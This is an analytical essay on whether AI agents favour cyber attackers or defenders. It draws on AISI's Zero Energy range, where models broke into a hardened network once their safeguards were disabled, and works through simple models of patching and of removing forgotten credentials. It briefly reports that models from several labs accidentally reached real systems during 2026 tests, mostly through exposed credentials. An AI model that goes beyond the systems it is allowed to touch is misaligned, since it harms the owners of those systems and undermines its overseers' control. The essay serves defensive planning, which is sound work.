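AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for different purposes and automated protection on its machines. The designers planted no route for an attacker to find, and the agents start without a password for the company's network. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

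Verizon found that criminals typically ask about $1,300 for access with an administrator account. At that price, a broker who paid $168 per attempt would break even if 13% of attempts succeeded, and one who paid $429 would need 33%. The break-even rate would have been much higher when the same work took an expert several days.

The real odds are unknown, because Zero Energy had no security team to respond to alerts. Fifteen hours is long enough for a company to interrupt an attack if someone checks the alerts every morning. AISI also lists several things that helped the agents. It had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

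Criminals may not have to wait long for similar models without safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. It warns that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since April.

### Passwords, open doors and software flaws

The two versions of ARTEMIS made 15 valid findings between them, some of which may overlap. Ten concerned default passwords, missing logins or access open to too many people. The other five included outdated software and badly configured websites. None of the ten is described as a forgotten account, so searching for stale grants wouldn't have fixed them. Giving every machine an owner might have helped, because an owner has a reason to change the factory password.

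AISI's ranges can't provide a comparable share, because their designers choose the weaknesses or try to leave none. In Zero Energy, the agents researched the hardened services and devised new techniques against them. The agents' goal was to obtain an administrator's password in scrambled form, so the credential was the target rather than the means of entry. Zero Energy also has no cloud sign-in service, real users or leftovers from old projects. AISI says such a network is unusual. It lacks almost everything that credential hygiene would clean up, so the test can't show how much a forgotten account would have helped.

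During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems, which nobody had designed to suit an agent. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, including exposed credentials. These accidents provide some evidence from real networks, but there were only a few, and "basic means" covers more than credentials.

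Britain's NCSC, which has the widest view of actual attacks, reported in late November that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September and that attackers' costs had fallen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". That supports spending on basic security rather than on defences against exotic threats, but old weaknesses include unpatched software as well as leaked passwords.

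### When both sides make more effort

Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes several uses of the term, including how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. CSET concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Larkfield only needs to know whether it will suffer more break-ins if both sides get the same agents.

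In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attackers and defenders shifts when both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises them as arguing that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low but can favour defenders when it is high.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share x of them, independently of each other. Defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they alone have found, which on average number

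100 × x × (1 − x)

| Share that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find few of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort gives attackers more flaws to exploit. But when both find nearly all of them, defenders have already fixed almost everything attackers discover.

The shift depends on defenders keeping up. If attackers find 90% of the flaws while defenders still find 10%, attackers can use 81% of all the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this objection about companies that lag on security, since Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in it. The pattern isn't universal either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military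 technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

Software makers do seem to be investing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, possibly because defenders were getting to the flaws first or because attackers hadn't yet caught up. A fix does nothing until customers install it, which took a median of 43 days in Verizon's data.

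### Why the supply of forgotten credentials may not run down

Every customer can install a software maker's fix for a flaw, but removing Joan's old grant protects only Larkfield. Every other company has to find its own leftover access, and companies keep creating more because employees try new tools, developers leave and projects end.

Suppose an industry produces 1,000 leftover credentials a year. Attackers find and misuse each one at a rate of r a year, and owners remove it at a rate of d a year. In the long run, the share that attackers reach first is

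r / (r + d)

If r is 0.1 and d is 0.9, attackers misuse 100 of each year's 1,000 leftovers. If agents make both sides ten times faster, attackers still misuse 100. If only attackers become ten times faster, the number rises to about 526. If only owners do, it falls to 11.

If attackers and defenders speed up equally, defenders therefore never get the relief that they eventually get in the example with 100 flaws. To do better, companies have to speed up more than attackers do, or create fewer leftovers. Halving the number of new leftovers halves the misuse, however fast the two sides work. A company can reduce that number by setting an end date when it creates an account for a temporary project.

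The contrast with software is only partial, because developers also keep writing new flaws and some credential problems have a shared fix. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all their customers' Drift tokens at once, and a manufacturer could give each server controller its own password. If the large cloud services cancelled any grant after 90 days without use, the number of forgotten employee grants would start to fall, even at companies with no clean-up programme. Applying the same rule to service accounts would be riskier, because some are used only once a year.

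Relative speed also matters after an attacker gets in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attacks on layered defences and finds that the chance of at least one breach is more sensitive to the relative speed of attackers and defenders than to the number of attacks. Suppose an intruder must pass five barriers, and the defender has an even chance of reacting in time at each one. About 3% of intruders get through. If intruders become twice as fast and defenders don't, the chance of passing each barrier rises from one half to two thirds, and about 13% get through. At the old speed, attackers would need about four times as many attempts to get through the same number of times.

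But a defender can choose to slow things down. The paper suggests human approval for risky actions, limits on transfers, and account lockouts. Attackers also sometimes slow down to avoid setting off alarms, in which case faster agents help them less.

### What defenders can do with the same agents

Larkfield can see all its own accounts, grants and permissions, whereas an outsider has to discover them. Larkfield can also give an agent inside access from the start and repeat the search whenever it likes.

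AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of AISI's own research platform that contained no real data. AI agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials. They found several serious problems, which AISI then fixed. The most interesting one took five steps to exploit and gave an ordinary user access to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model charges.

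Checking the results took the most work. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it used the most staff time because many of its reports were exaggerated or wrong, and the most experienced engineers had to sort through them. Having an agent test the live copy produced more conclusive findings, because the agent had to show that an attack worked.

The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial system raised no security alert about the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials. A company that relies on detection may therefore want to test its own alarms with an agent.

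Attackers can also learn to avoid alarms. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, compares the two sides by dividing the added harm from one more unit of the attacker's AI by the reduction in harm from one more unit of the defender's. If an extra unit of attacker AI raises the chance of a breach by two percentage points and an extra unit of defender AI lowers it by five, the ratio is 0.4 and the defender has the advantage.

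In this model, attackers' AI both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect grows with the defender's investment, so an early advantage for defenders can shrink as they spend more. This is roughly the reverse of the order Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

This model fits an alarm that attackers can study well, but it doesn't fit deleting accounts, because no agent, however good, can log in to an account that no longer exists. This may be the best argument for using defenders' AI to remove access as well as to watch for misuse.

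### Outages and the last hundred accounts

Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent can clearly tell when an attempt works, and it can usually try again after a failure. Defenders find success harder to recognise, and they act on systems that people are using, so a bad patch can cut off everyone who works from home. Martin reports Chismon's remark that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they can complain to the defenders. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it.

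This argument is strong against letting an agent reconfigure a company's network, but much weaker against letting it remove Joan's grant. The NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Removing Joan's grant affects one person, breaks at most a booking tool, and takes her a minute to undo. The effects of disabling the account that sends payroll totals every January are harder to predict, though it is still easy to reverse. By these criteria, Larkfield could automate much of its work on employees' grants before it automates patching.

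Defenders also have to cover forgotten credentials, any of which might be enough to let an attacker in. A report from the US National Academies repeats the common saying that defenders must protect every asset at all times, while attackers need to succeed only once. The saying applies fairly well to forgotten credentials, but it exaggerates in general, since an intruder who has to pass several barriers can be caught at any of them.

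Suppose a company has 2,000 leftover credentials, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving an attacker who tries it a serious foothold. An attacker who tries them all is almost certain to get one. Removing 1,900 of the credentials only lowers that chance to 63%. Removing 80 of the remaining 100 lowers it to 18%.

An attacker who could afford only 20 attempts would also have had an 18% chance, even with all 2,000 leftovers in place. The old cost of an attempt therefore gave the company as much protection as deleting 1,980 credentials would now. A half-finished clean-up may also achieve little against a thorough attacker whose attempts are cheap. The last removals can be the most valuable, unlike in the Gordon-Loeb model, where each dollar achieves less than the one before. Those removals are often the slowest, because companies delete the easy credentials first.

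The calculation exaggerates the problem if attackers can't find most of the leftover credentials or if trying hundreds of them sets off an alarm. It also treats them all as equally dangerous, so it understates the benefit of a partial clean-up that starts with the accounts that can read everyone's mail.

### Predictions for patching and hygiene

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well models exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

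The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at 262% above their 2025 level, but they had also received large amounts of free computing to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

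The review doesn't discuss credentials. Its tests measure skill with software flaws, so they could show a growing need for patching but not for credential hygiene. A model that gets better at exploits may also get better at working out what a stolen key gives access to, but none of the tests would distinguish the two skills.

In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that AI has so far helped defenders do more and respond faster, but that the newest models may help attackers more than defenders. One reason is that the best models are becoming more expensive to run, which could hurt defenders who have to run them across every system, while attackers can concentrate on a few targets.

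AISI's exercise suggests that model charges weren't yet a serious obstacle for a single organisation, and that staff time cost more. If Withers is right about future costs, those costs would favour deleting accounts over patching and detection, because a deleted account needs no further attention, while software needs patches for as long as a company uses it and alarms have to run constantly.

The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy gives priority to software and exposure. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it told IT teams to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. This is reasonable because agents can break into a network even when it has few leftover credentials. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, faster patching may be most urgent while attackers and defenders are still finding different flaws, and could become less urgent if defenders catch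 up. Removing forgotten credentials will not become less urgent in this way unless companies produce fewer of them.

AISI could test the two priorities by building four copies of Zero Energy, one for each combination of forgotten accounts (present or removed) and patches (current or outdated). Ten runs on each would cost only about $6,700 in model charges at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Since that model already succeeds every time, AISI would need to compare how much time and cost each fix adds to the attack.
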